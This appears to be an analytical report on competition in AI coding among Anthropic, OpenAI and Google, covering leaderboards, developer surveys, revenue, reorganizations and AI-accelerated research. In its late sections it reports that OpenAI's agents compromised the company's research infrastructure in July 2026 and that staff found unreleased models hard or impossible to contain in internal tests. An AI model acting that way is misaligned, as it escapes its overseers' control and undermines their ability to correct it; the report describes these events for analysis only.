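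Anthropic stayed in front in June 2026 on Arena's lists of the best model at each price. Claude Opus 4.7 topped the June 5 list with a score of 1567, and Claude Fable 5 topped the June 19 list with 1654, although Anthropic had already had to switch Fable 5 off. The next company on each list was Chinese. On June 5 it was Alibaba, 30 points behind at less than a sixth of the price, and on June 19 it was Z.ai, 61 points behind at less than a tenth. These lists omit any model that a cheaper one beats, so they don't show how far behind OpenAI was. In July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's coding score from votes cast since July 1, when the model returned.

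By December 2026 OpenAI led in at least one category. Arena had split the board that February into HTML, for pages built as a single document, and React, for applications with many files. In Arena's HTML ranking of December 4, OpenAI held the top four places, with GPT-6.2 Astra 82 points above Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra, which joined the board on September 5, also ranked above every Claude model, including those released later, so OpenAI probably took first place in this category in September.

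### What the votes leave out

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes the most serious criticism of Arena's methods. Its main complaint is that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, the company's original text leaderboard, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI also each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, which labs can use to train models for the kinds of requests Arena's users make.

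Private testing raises scores because every rating is partly luck. The rating of OpenAI's best coding model in January 2026 had a margin of error of 16 points. If a lab tested 27 equally good versions with that much error, the highest-rated one would score about 16 points too high on average. That would be half of Anthropic's January lead, but less than a fifth of its April lead.

Arena has since made changes that help, though they don't give smaller labs equal access to the data. If a lab tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should remove most of the effect of luck. It also discards votes from users with abnormal voting patterns and votes cast after a model has revealed its identity.

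Another criticism is that the votes cover a narrow range of work. Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* quotes a complaint from Meta's side that such rankings are often skewed towards a very specific set of uses. Meta was not a neutral critic, since it had tested more versions on the board than anyone, but the point applies well to coding. Models on the original WebDev board were instructed to build web pages with particular tools. Voters compared the finished apps, so their votes are weak evidence of whether another programmer could maintain the code.

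Arena's newer ranking of coding agents, the *Coding Index* (2026), covers more kinds of work than the HTML vote and gives a very different order. It uses sessions in which people give an agent their own tasks, and it scores the agent on whether it completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, how well it followed directions, and how reliably it used the command line. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with a score of 1487 and GPT-6.2 Astra was sixth with 1313. In the HTML vote twelve days later, GPT-6.2 Astra was first and Fable 5.2 was sixth.

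Both rankings can be right, because building an attractive page is a different job from working through a user's own project. The second is closer to most professional programmers' daily work. But much of Fable 5.2's lead came from high effort. At its highest effort setting, it typically took an hour and cost $33.11 per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 19 minutes and cost $5.53. Claude Opus 5.5 on a lower setting cost $4.71 and scored 1315, almost the same as Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a preliminary score of 1327 at $4.55 per task. The three companies were therefore about level at around five dollars a task.

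Fable 5.2's lead was also smaller on the simplest signal, whether the agent completed the task. On that measure, it led GPT-6.2 Astra by 61 points instead of 174 and was slightly behind Anthropic's own Sonnet 5.5.

### Surveys of developers

Surveys can reach programmers who would never visit a voting site, but they mostly ask about tools rather than models. GitHub Copilot and Cursor both offer models from several labs, so a developer who uses one of them may be using Claude, GPT or Gemini.

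Da Luz notes in *What Developers Learned From the 2025 Stack Overflow Survey About AI* that OpenAI's GPT models were the most used, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was the most admired. Millions of people already had ChatGPT, so programmers' use of it did not necessarily mean they thought it was the best at coding.

JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, has surveyed developers often enough to show a trend. Its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) covers 24,534 developers from April to June 2025. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 in January 2026, and *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 from May to July. The table gives the share of professional developers who used each tool at work, with a dash where the reports give no figure.

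| Tool | April–June 2025 | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 3% | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | – | 3% | 16% |
| Google Antigravity | Not yet released | 6% | 6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Cursor | – | 18% | 12% |

OpenAI's Codex grew faster than Claude Code in early 2026, but from a small base, and Claude Code added more users. In January, Claude Code had six times as many users as Codex. By the summer it had only about two and a half times as many, though its lead had grown from 15 to 23 percentage points.

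The January figure also understates OpenAI's position. At that time, 28% of developers used the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot for programming at work, while 7% used Claude's. OpenAI may still have had more programmers using its products overall than Anthropic did. The surveys don't show which company had more because many people use more than one product.

Codex use grew partly because more developers had heard of it. Awareness rose from 27% of developers to 65% after OpenAI launched a desktop app and promoted Codex inside ChatGPT. The share of developers who knew of Codex and used it also rose, from about one in nine in January to about a quarter, which brought usage to 16% of all developers. At January's rate, usage would have reached only 7%. Claude Code had a similar rate in September 2025, when roughly a quarter of the developers who had heard of it used it at work.

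Codex's users also seem to rely more heavily on agents. JetBrains (2026) found that 42% of developers whose main tool is Codex generate over four-fifths of their code with agents, compared with 32% of those who mainly use Claude Code. JetBrains suggests that Claude Code now has a broader audience that no longer consists mainly of advanced users. That is plausible, since a tool that doubles its share in half a year has to attract some less committed users.

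A 2026 survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, also ranked Claude Code first. According to COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot*, 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code and 42% used Cursor. At companies with more than 10,000 employees, Copilot was more common, at 56%. The Pixel Pioneers' *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), a repost of the survey, adds that Codex was also more common at smaller companies.

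Newsletter readers are probably keener on new tools than most programmers, so the 75% is not a reliable estimate for developers in general. JetBrains took more care to get a representative sample for its January survey, recruiting mainly through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI and weighting the answers by region, experience and familiarity with its own products. JetBrains sells coding agents that compete with both Claude Code and Codex, so it has no obvious reason to favor either.

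Even good surveys disagree about how many developers use coding agents daily. JetBrains found that 68% of professional developers did in the middle of 2026, while Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports 40% of developers in April. Use was growing fast, but a couple of months of growth can hardly explain the whole difference. Changes within one series of surveys are much more reliable evidence than differences between two series.

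### Spending on OpenRouter

Usage records don't rely on people's own accounts of what they do. The best public ones come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) tracked spending on programming there from May to November 2025. Anthropic's share was above 60% for most of that period and first fell below 60% in the week of November 17. Google's held steady at about 15%, and OpenAI's rose from roughly 2% in July to 8%.

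These are shares of spending, and Claude models cost more. In spring 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google charged $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a token is a short piece of text). If a developer had sent the same amount of text to each, Anthropic would have received 71% of the money. At that price ratio, a four-to-one lead in spending means a lead of less than two to one in use.

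OpenRouter also has a very small share of the market, just under 1% according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its records don't include people who use ChatGPT directly, and some large customers such as Cursor either don't use it or don't disclose that they do. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen to shop around, which makes it hard to accept the claim by Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the data is representative.

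The classification is also rough, because an automatic system decides whether a prompt concerns programming from its first 1,000 characters at most, and it checks only about one prompt in 400. The comparison also leaves out xAI, whose coding model had been free for a time. None of this is likely to have turned a small Anthropic lead into 60% against 8%, but the exact shares may not hold outside OpenRouter.

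### One model or several

How hard a lagging lab will try depends partly on whether developers want two good coding models or only the best one, as the model of joint profits showed. The evidence on which they want is mixed.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked at two popular coding apps on OpenRouter, Cline and Roo Code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in both, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, and several others were well behind. Fradkin concluded that users did not see any single model as the best for coding. But these are totals for each app, and they would look the same if each user used only one model and users disagreed about which was best.

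Data on individual companies point more towards loyalty. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure to show that the share of firms using several models rises over time, though most firms still concentrate their use on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting with several models and then settling on one. JetBrains' figures from the summer of 2026 fit that account, since Claude Code was the main tool for about four-fifths of its users.

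Some programmers divide their work between Claude and Codex. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes how engineers at SemiAnalysis worked after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Several began a new feature with Claude, which was better at open-ended work, then switched to Codex to fix bugs and solve harder, narrower problems. In one trial, they asked both for a new data dashboard modeled on an existing one. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the homepage but invented many of the numbers. GPT-5.5 left out the homepage, but its data were much more accurate.

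A developer with that experience has good reason to pay for both. But the evidence comes from only one firm, whose engineers test AI models as part of their jobs.

### Revenue

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion. Annualized revenue projects sales from a recent period, usually a month, over a full year, so Claude Code was bringing in a little over $200 million a month.

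Codex's revenue is hard to compare fairly with Claude Code's because developers can use Codex through an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, and no one can say how much of the monthly fee pays for coding. Anthropic also earns coding income outside Claude Code, since companies such as Cursor pay for Claude and resell it in their own products.

Revenue from business customers as a whole is easier to compare. Axios reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on that measure by spring 2026. Anthropic's total annualized revenue had reached $30 billion, a target it had set for the end of the year. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for revenue and users.

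Estimates of each lab's share of business spending need more caution, because Menlo Ventures, which publishes some of the most widely quoted ones, invests in Anthropic. The reports of one lab overtaking another in revenue are stronger evidence, but that revenue comes from all kinds of work, so they can't show how much of Anthropic's gain came from coding.

### How quickly preference follows the scores

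Developers adopt new models quickly. Fradkin tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and found that demand for a new model jumped at release and levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama did not visibly change. Most of the people who switched were already Anthropic's customers.

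Customers took much longer to switch companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best launch score on SWE-bench Verified for about three weeks that spring. On Aider's coding benchmark, it scored 72.9%, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3.7 without extended reasoning, and it cost less than half as much. Its use on OpenRouter rose quickly but stayed below Claude 3.7's, which did not noticeably fall. Google at first limited how often developers could use the free version, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

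GPT-5 was about level with Anthropic's best model in August 2025, and OpenAI's share of programming spending on OpenRouter then rose by six percentage points over about four months. At that rate, most leads in launch scores were too short to have had much effect on spending. Google's lead in November 2025, an extreme case, lasted six days.

Anthropic's lead in Code Arena votes jumped in February 2026 after the release of Opus 4.6, but outside retests showed the leading models roughly equal, and OpenAI held the highest launch score on SWE-bench Pro. Either voters were responding to something the tests did not measure, such as how the web apps looked, or Anthropic had improved most at the kind of work Code Arena measures.

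GPT-5.5 is the best example of developers' preferences following a change in ability. It had a large lead on the DeepSWE benchmark at release. Before then, nearly all of SemiAnalysis's engineers used Claude Code exclusively. After a few weeks of early access, most were switching between Claude and Codex. Although OpenAI provided that access, Kan and colleagues admit to a reputation for promoting Claude, so the change is fairly convincing. Codex also rose in JetBrains' surveys over the same months. Claude Code grew as well, which suggests that many of Codex's new users came from other tools or were new to agents.

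Developers' preference for a new model can shift in days or weeks, but a company's share of developers changes over months. When a lab briefly leads a benchmark, it gets attention and some developers try its model. It probably has to stay close to the front through several releases to take many customers from a rival.

### Habit, quality, price and access

Habit explains some of the delay. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early users of a model keep using it far longer than later users do. Arena saw a related effect when it switched some ordinary chats on its text boards to blind comparisons partway through. Voters favored models from the company that had supplied the earlier answers, and Arena now corrects for this.

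Habit did little to keep developers using Copilot and Cursor, which both lost ground in the first half of 2026 although most developers knew them. Contracts can't explain why OpenRouter users stay loyal either, since they can change models by choosing another name. Many business customers also avoid contracts, and several told Axios that their technical teams were refusing long commitments so that they could change supplier.

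A better explanation for Anthropic's popularity up to mid-2026 is that developers liked something about its models that benchmarks did not measure. Voters in blind comparisons didn't know which company made an app or what it cost, and they still chose Claude by a clear margin. In January 2026 Claude Code also had the highest satisfaction rating of any tool in JetBrains' survey, at 91%. SemiAnalysis's engineers gave one possible reason when they said that Claude was better at working out what they meant from a short instruction, while Codex often took them too literally.

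Part of that quality comes from the product around the model. Some engineers at SemiAnalysis preferred Claude Code because it let them move a session from a laptop to a phone, which Codex did not allow. Three product bugs affected Claude Code between March 4 and April 20, 2026, and users blamed the model for getting worse. Anthropic denied degrading it on purpose and later published an account of the bugs. GPT-5.5 came out just afterward, so some developers may have been unusually ready to try Codex.

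Low prices do not explain Claude's lead, because it was usually the expensive choice. Some of SemiAnalysis's engineers paid six times the normal rate to get answers two and a half times faster. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and total spending hardly changes. Cheap models have not come to dominate either, although Demirer and colleagues found that open-source ones cost about 90% less than closed models of the same ability.

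Price may count for more now that the leading labs themselves offer good, cheaper models. In autumn 2026, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35% for $6.17 a task and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at +13.72% for $0.75. In the December HTML vote, GPT-6.2 Sol beat Opus 5.5 by 64 points at about a sixth of the cost.

Access matters most in large companies, where programmers may not be free to choose their tools. In January 2026 Copilot's share was 29% among all developers but 40% at companies with more than 5,000 employees. COR Summit attributes the similar pattern in The Pragmatic Engineer's survey to slow purchasing, existing contracts with GitHub and IT departments' preference for Microsoft products. Claude Code did best at small startups, where developers can usually install what they like, so its popularity there is better evidence of preference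 than Copilot's popularity at large companies.

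## How rivals responded and whether a lead feeds on itself

By early 2026, Anthropic's popularity with professional developers had become a business problem for its rivals, and both OpenAI and Google reorganized around coding. The lead can alternate simply because labs launch models at different times, so evidence that labs react to each other has to come from what they change after falling behind.

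### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's rise should be a "wake-up call." OpenAI had spent the previous year on the Sora video app, the Atlas web browser, shopping features for ChatGPT and a hardware device. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo said. According to Quartz's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, chief executive Sam Altman and research chief Mark Chen were already identifying lower-priority work.

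The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy*, citing the same report, adds that OpenAI had often moved computing capacity between teams at short notice. Frontier labs never have enough computing capacity, so whatever they use for a video generator is unavailable for a coding model.

OpenAI first planned to move Sora's video features into ChatGPT, but it closed Sora before the end of March. Heath (2026) reports in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* that OpenAI was winding down such side projects to shift resources towards coding agents, which it had come to see as useful for much more than coding. Codex's product lead, Alexander Embiricos, told Heath that OpenAI planned to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them learn anything new.

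Codex did well afterwards. Its share of professional developers rose from 3% in January to 16% by the summer. GPT-5.5 had a large lead on DeepSWE that spring, and by September GPT-6 Astra was about level with Anthropic's best models. But some of this came too early for the cuts to explain it. Around the time of the meeting, Simo posted that Codex had more than two million weekly users, already about four times as many as in January. GPT-5.5 came out the following month, so OpenAI had probably started training it before the meeting. Astra is the first model that the extra resources could plausibly have improved much.

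OpenAI was not clearly behind on benchmarks when Simo spoke. The leading models were level in outside retests, and OpenAI held the top launch score on SWE-bench Pro and first place on Epoch's general index. But it was behind in business revenue and in developers' use of its coding agent, so customers' choices seem to have caused the alarm.

Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* notes that Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" earlier, in December 2025, when Google's new Gemini model topped the leaderboard rankings, and had put other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. New launches continued, however. Simo used the phrase again in March but also told staff that "declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense," so declaring a code red is poor evidence of a change in effort. Closing Sora is much better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product that had briefly been number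 one in Apple's App Store.

### Google's strike team

Google responded in April. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* summarizes a report by The Information that Google DeepMind had formed a team to improve Gemini's programming, partly because Google's own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better. The team's leader, Sebastian Borgeaud, previously ran pretraining for Gemini, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The team worked on long tasks such as writing software from scratch.

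"We must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution," Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in an internal memo. He also required every Gemini engineer to use Google's internal agents for complex tasks, and Google ranked teams by how much they used its coding tool, Jetski. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* reports that Google was also behind in using AI itself. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's code was written with AI, while Anthropic claimed nearly all of its own was.

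By July Google was reorganizing the team. The Information reported that Google wanted the team to change how the company trains its models, and had widened its work from coding to other office tasks, such as making presentations. Google also made the short-term group permanent. The reorganization could mean that the first attempt had disappointed Google, or that it had gone well enough to expand.

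The Gemini 4 models followed in the autumn, and Gemini 4 Carbon came within two points of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. The strike team may have helped, but the timing is equally consistent with Google's general progress, since Google had been close to the front before and had briefly led in November 2025.

The evidence for these two reorganizations varies in quality:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
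| Codex passed two million weekly users, about four times January's number | Simo's public post |
| OpenAI planned to bring Codex to ChatGPT's users | Embiricos, speaking on the record |
| Simo called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" | Remarks to staff that the Wall Street Journal obtained |
| Brin wanted Google to close a gap in coding agents | Internal memo that The Information quoted |
| Google researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better | The Information's reporting from inside Google |
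| Google widened the strike team's work | Unnamed people, in The Information |

Quartz, The Decoder and Tech Brew all relied on the Wall Street Journal for Simo's remarks, so their agreement adds no confirmation.

OpenAI and Google also had reasons unrelated to Anthropic to invest in coding. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Tech Brew that business customers offered OpenAI larger and more predictable revenue, and that the return on coding was clearer. Executives may also exaggerate a rival's threat to get staff to work harder. Their remarks are still good evidence that Anthropic's success affected both companies' plans, but much weaker evidence that the changes in plans produced the better models that came later, because nobody can observe what the companies would have built without those changes.

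Both companies put more effort into the area where they thought they were losing, unlike the follower in a preemption model, who gives up as soon as a rival gets ahead.

### How a lead could feed on itself

Brin also cared about coding because, he told employees, a strong coding agent was a step towards AI that can improve itself. Such an agent, combined with AI that handles mathematics and experiments, could eventually automate much of the work of AI researchers.

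A lead in AI coding could feed on itself. The lab with the best coding agent could build its next model faster, and that model would give it a better agent for building the one after. For the lead to keep growing, better coding models have to speed up the lab's own research substantially, and rivals have to be unable to match the gain in time.

The last of these conditions is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a lab's speed depends only on how good its current AI is, and two labs follow the same path three months apart. The follower reaches each level of ability three months after the leader, then moves as fast as the leader did from that level. It therefore stays exactly three months behind, however strongly better AI speeds up research.

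When both labs speed up equally, the gap in points grows even if the follower stays three months behind. That lag is a gap of 3.5 points when both labs gain 14 points a year, and 7 points when they gain 28. A chart of scores would then appear to show the leader pulling away.

The lag itself will lengthen only if the leader gets more speed from a model of a given quality than the follower does on reaching the same quality, for example because the leader has more computing power to run experiments. A constant lag could also become decisive if labs came to make so much progress in three months that the leader could shut its rivals out.

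### What the labs' own figures show

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much their researchers use AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's report of November 18. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

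That is fast progress for seven months, though OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents, and that would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

OpenAI's agents were also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, the work of writing the software OpenAI needs to run finished models for its users.

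OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a sense of how quickly usage grew. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. The agents' total running time rose from 3.1 workdays for each human workday to 5.7 per researcher. Running time is a poor measure of quality, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop." In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

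Interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, which drew roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's general index in November. This is the most direct sign that a coding agent has helped a lab compete, and that lab was catching up at the time. The claim needs some caution because it comes from interviews at the company that sells Codex.

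Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, covers similar ground. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic also described several tests of research ability:

- Claude had to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.
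- Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two people closed 23% in about a week. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.
- Several Claude models suggested the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5.

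In the first two tests, people chose the problem and how to score the answer. The third comes closer to testing research judgment, but Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced in August. AI already does much of the labor of research at both labs, but people still choose most of the direction.

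### How much faster research has become

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code does not necessarily mean better models, and speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before.

A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share s of the original work k times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

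1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding took half of an engineer's time and AI made coding eight times faster, the whole job would be only 1.8 times faster. If coding took 80% of the time, the job would be 3.3 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already reached this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

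In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. If AI sped up the work it took over eightfold, it would have to have taken over about 86% of the original work to produce that gain. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR, which has been more critical of such surveys, reviewed another Anthropic staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them (METR, 2026).

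Thomas Kwa, whose analysis some colleagues at METR dispute, argued that if every line of useful code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning or review, that work would limit how much code anyone could produce. An engineer who spent half the day on other work could at most double their output. Eight times as much code therefore means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the new code needs less of it. Anthropic gives an example that could fit the second explanation. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

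METR has also measured the speed of model improvement directly, which avoids the problem of counting code. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on the company's own version of the Epoch index, a method described in Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

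METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. METR had no comparison group, and it thought other factors had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Most of the tests have clear right answers, and AI improves most easily on tasks of that kind. Anthropic blacked out more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

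Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2," according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

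A nearly twofold speed-up is large for any research organization, though far smaller than the figures for lines of code would suggest. The evidence makes a substantial speed-up at Anthropic likely.

### Whether rivals get the same gain

Coding agents can widen one lab's lead only if that lab gains more from them than its rivals do. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but the public figures don't show which lab benefits more because they measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents finished alone. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, as summarized by The Rundown AI, is the share of its research and development work that Claude led, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

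When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.9. The difference could mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Even if Anthropic did speed up more, it was catching up on the general index, not extending a lead. After adjusting for launch dates, it was about three and a half months behind OpenAI on that index until June 2026, when it drew level. If a lead in general ability strongly reinforced itself, OpenAI should have been moving further ahead during those months.

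The software index supports this argument less, since Anthropic may have led on software for much of the period. But OpenAI closed most of the gap with Fable 5 on FrontierCode within three months, while Anthropic's engineers had the stronger public model and probably an even stronger private one.

Faster progress also shortens the time a follower needs to close a given gap. Fable 5.2's opening lead of about five points equaled 4.3 months of progress at the earlier pace of 14 points a year. If the frontier were now moving 1.9 times as fast, a follower could make up those five points in about 2.3 months.

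### Money, computing power and people

A lead could also reinforce itself because a better model brings in more revenue from customers, which pays for computing power that helps build the next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. If that difference had lasted, Anthropic could soon have bought far more chips than OpenAI.

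Such a difference can't last long, though. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion by spring 2026, and growing tenfold a year for two more years would take it to $3 trillion. Labs can also get computing power without increasing revenue. OpenAI freed some up by closing a video app, and Google can pay for its AI research with money from its other businesses.

Computing power could limit the whole process, and OpenAI described it as a limit that may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. When a hundred agents can each propose an experiment, the lab that can run more of those experiments has an advantage, even if its agents are slightly worse. That could help the leader or the follower, depending on which has more chips.

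Usage data may also give a company an advantage. The Next Web reported that Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub. Coding sessions can show a company where its model fails and how people correct it, although privacy rules limit what it can use for training. Companies that are behind have partial substitutes for this data. Google had fewer outside users of its coding tools and was relying more on models trained on its internal code. It can't release those models, because they contain trade secrets, but its engineers can use them to build public ones.

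Hiring seems to matter less than in most industries. METR's estimate implies that about a fifth of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from factors other than AI, and extra staff would be only one of those factors. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that a lab with good agents and fewer people could keep up with a larger one.

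### What closes the gaps

Methods spread between labs. Reasoning models arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and Anthropic offered extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet five months later. A rival can benefit without the details, because knowing that an approach works is enough to justify spending money on it.

Labs try to slow this down. Anthropic told METR that it aimed its redactions at information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently thinks that some of its advantage comes from ideas a rival could use quickly, not only from chips or customers.

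Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined it in August 2024. People who move between labs can pass on a sense of which experiments are worth trying, and choosing experiments is the part of research that agents still do worst. Nobody outside the labs can measure how much these moves contribute when a lab catches up.

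In distillation, a lab gives a stronger model many tasks and trains its own model on the answers. This suits coding well, because automatic tests can remove most of the bad answers before training. But the lab needs a great deal of access to the stronger model, and Fable 5 has classifiers meant to detect distillation attempts. Copying answers also doesn't by itself teach a model to do tasks that the stronger model fails, so distillation helps a lab get close to the leader more than it helps the lab move ahead.

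The overall rankings suggest that these forces are strong among the leading companies and weaker further back. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of each other on Arena's ratings in March 2026: Anthropic (1503), xAI (1495), Google (1494) and OpenAI (1481). By Arena's formula, Anthropic's best model would win only about 53% of comparisons with OpenAI's. These ratings cover general conversation, but Anthropic had a much larger lead in Arena's coding votes at the time.

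However, the gap between the best closed model and the best model that anyone can download grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Copying had not been enough to prevent this, although Chinese labs did much better on some coding tests later in 2026.

Once the leading lab puts a model on sale, engineers at rival labs can use it too, unless the seller's terms or safeguards prevent them. The leader's advantage in tools is then only the gap between its best internal model and the best model its rival has built or can buy.

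Safety controls can also close a gap, because they tend to affect the strongest model first. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this later stage of training, models practice tasks and receive rewards for success.

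OpenAI added further restrictions on August 7, after early signs that Astra, its best model, might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing capacity assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset most of that drop. OpenAI still announced Astra on September 3, so any delay probably lasted only weeks.

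Anthropic's position on slowing down is consistent with a close race. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab would only change who leads. A company that thought its lead was secure would expect to keep it through a temporary pause.

### The models outsiders can't test

All these comparisons depend heavily on models on sale, and both leading labs have better ones. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

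The sources are anonymous, and some want their employers to slow down, which could bias their accounts. Their claim that much stronger models exist is easy to believe, though, because some of those models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company disputed that stronger models exist or said whose is better, and mathematical proofs can't show who is ahead in coding.

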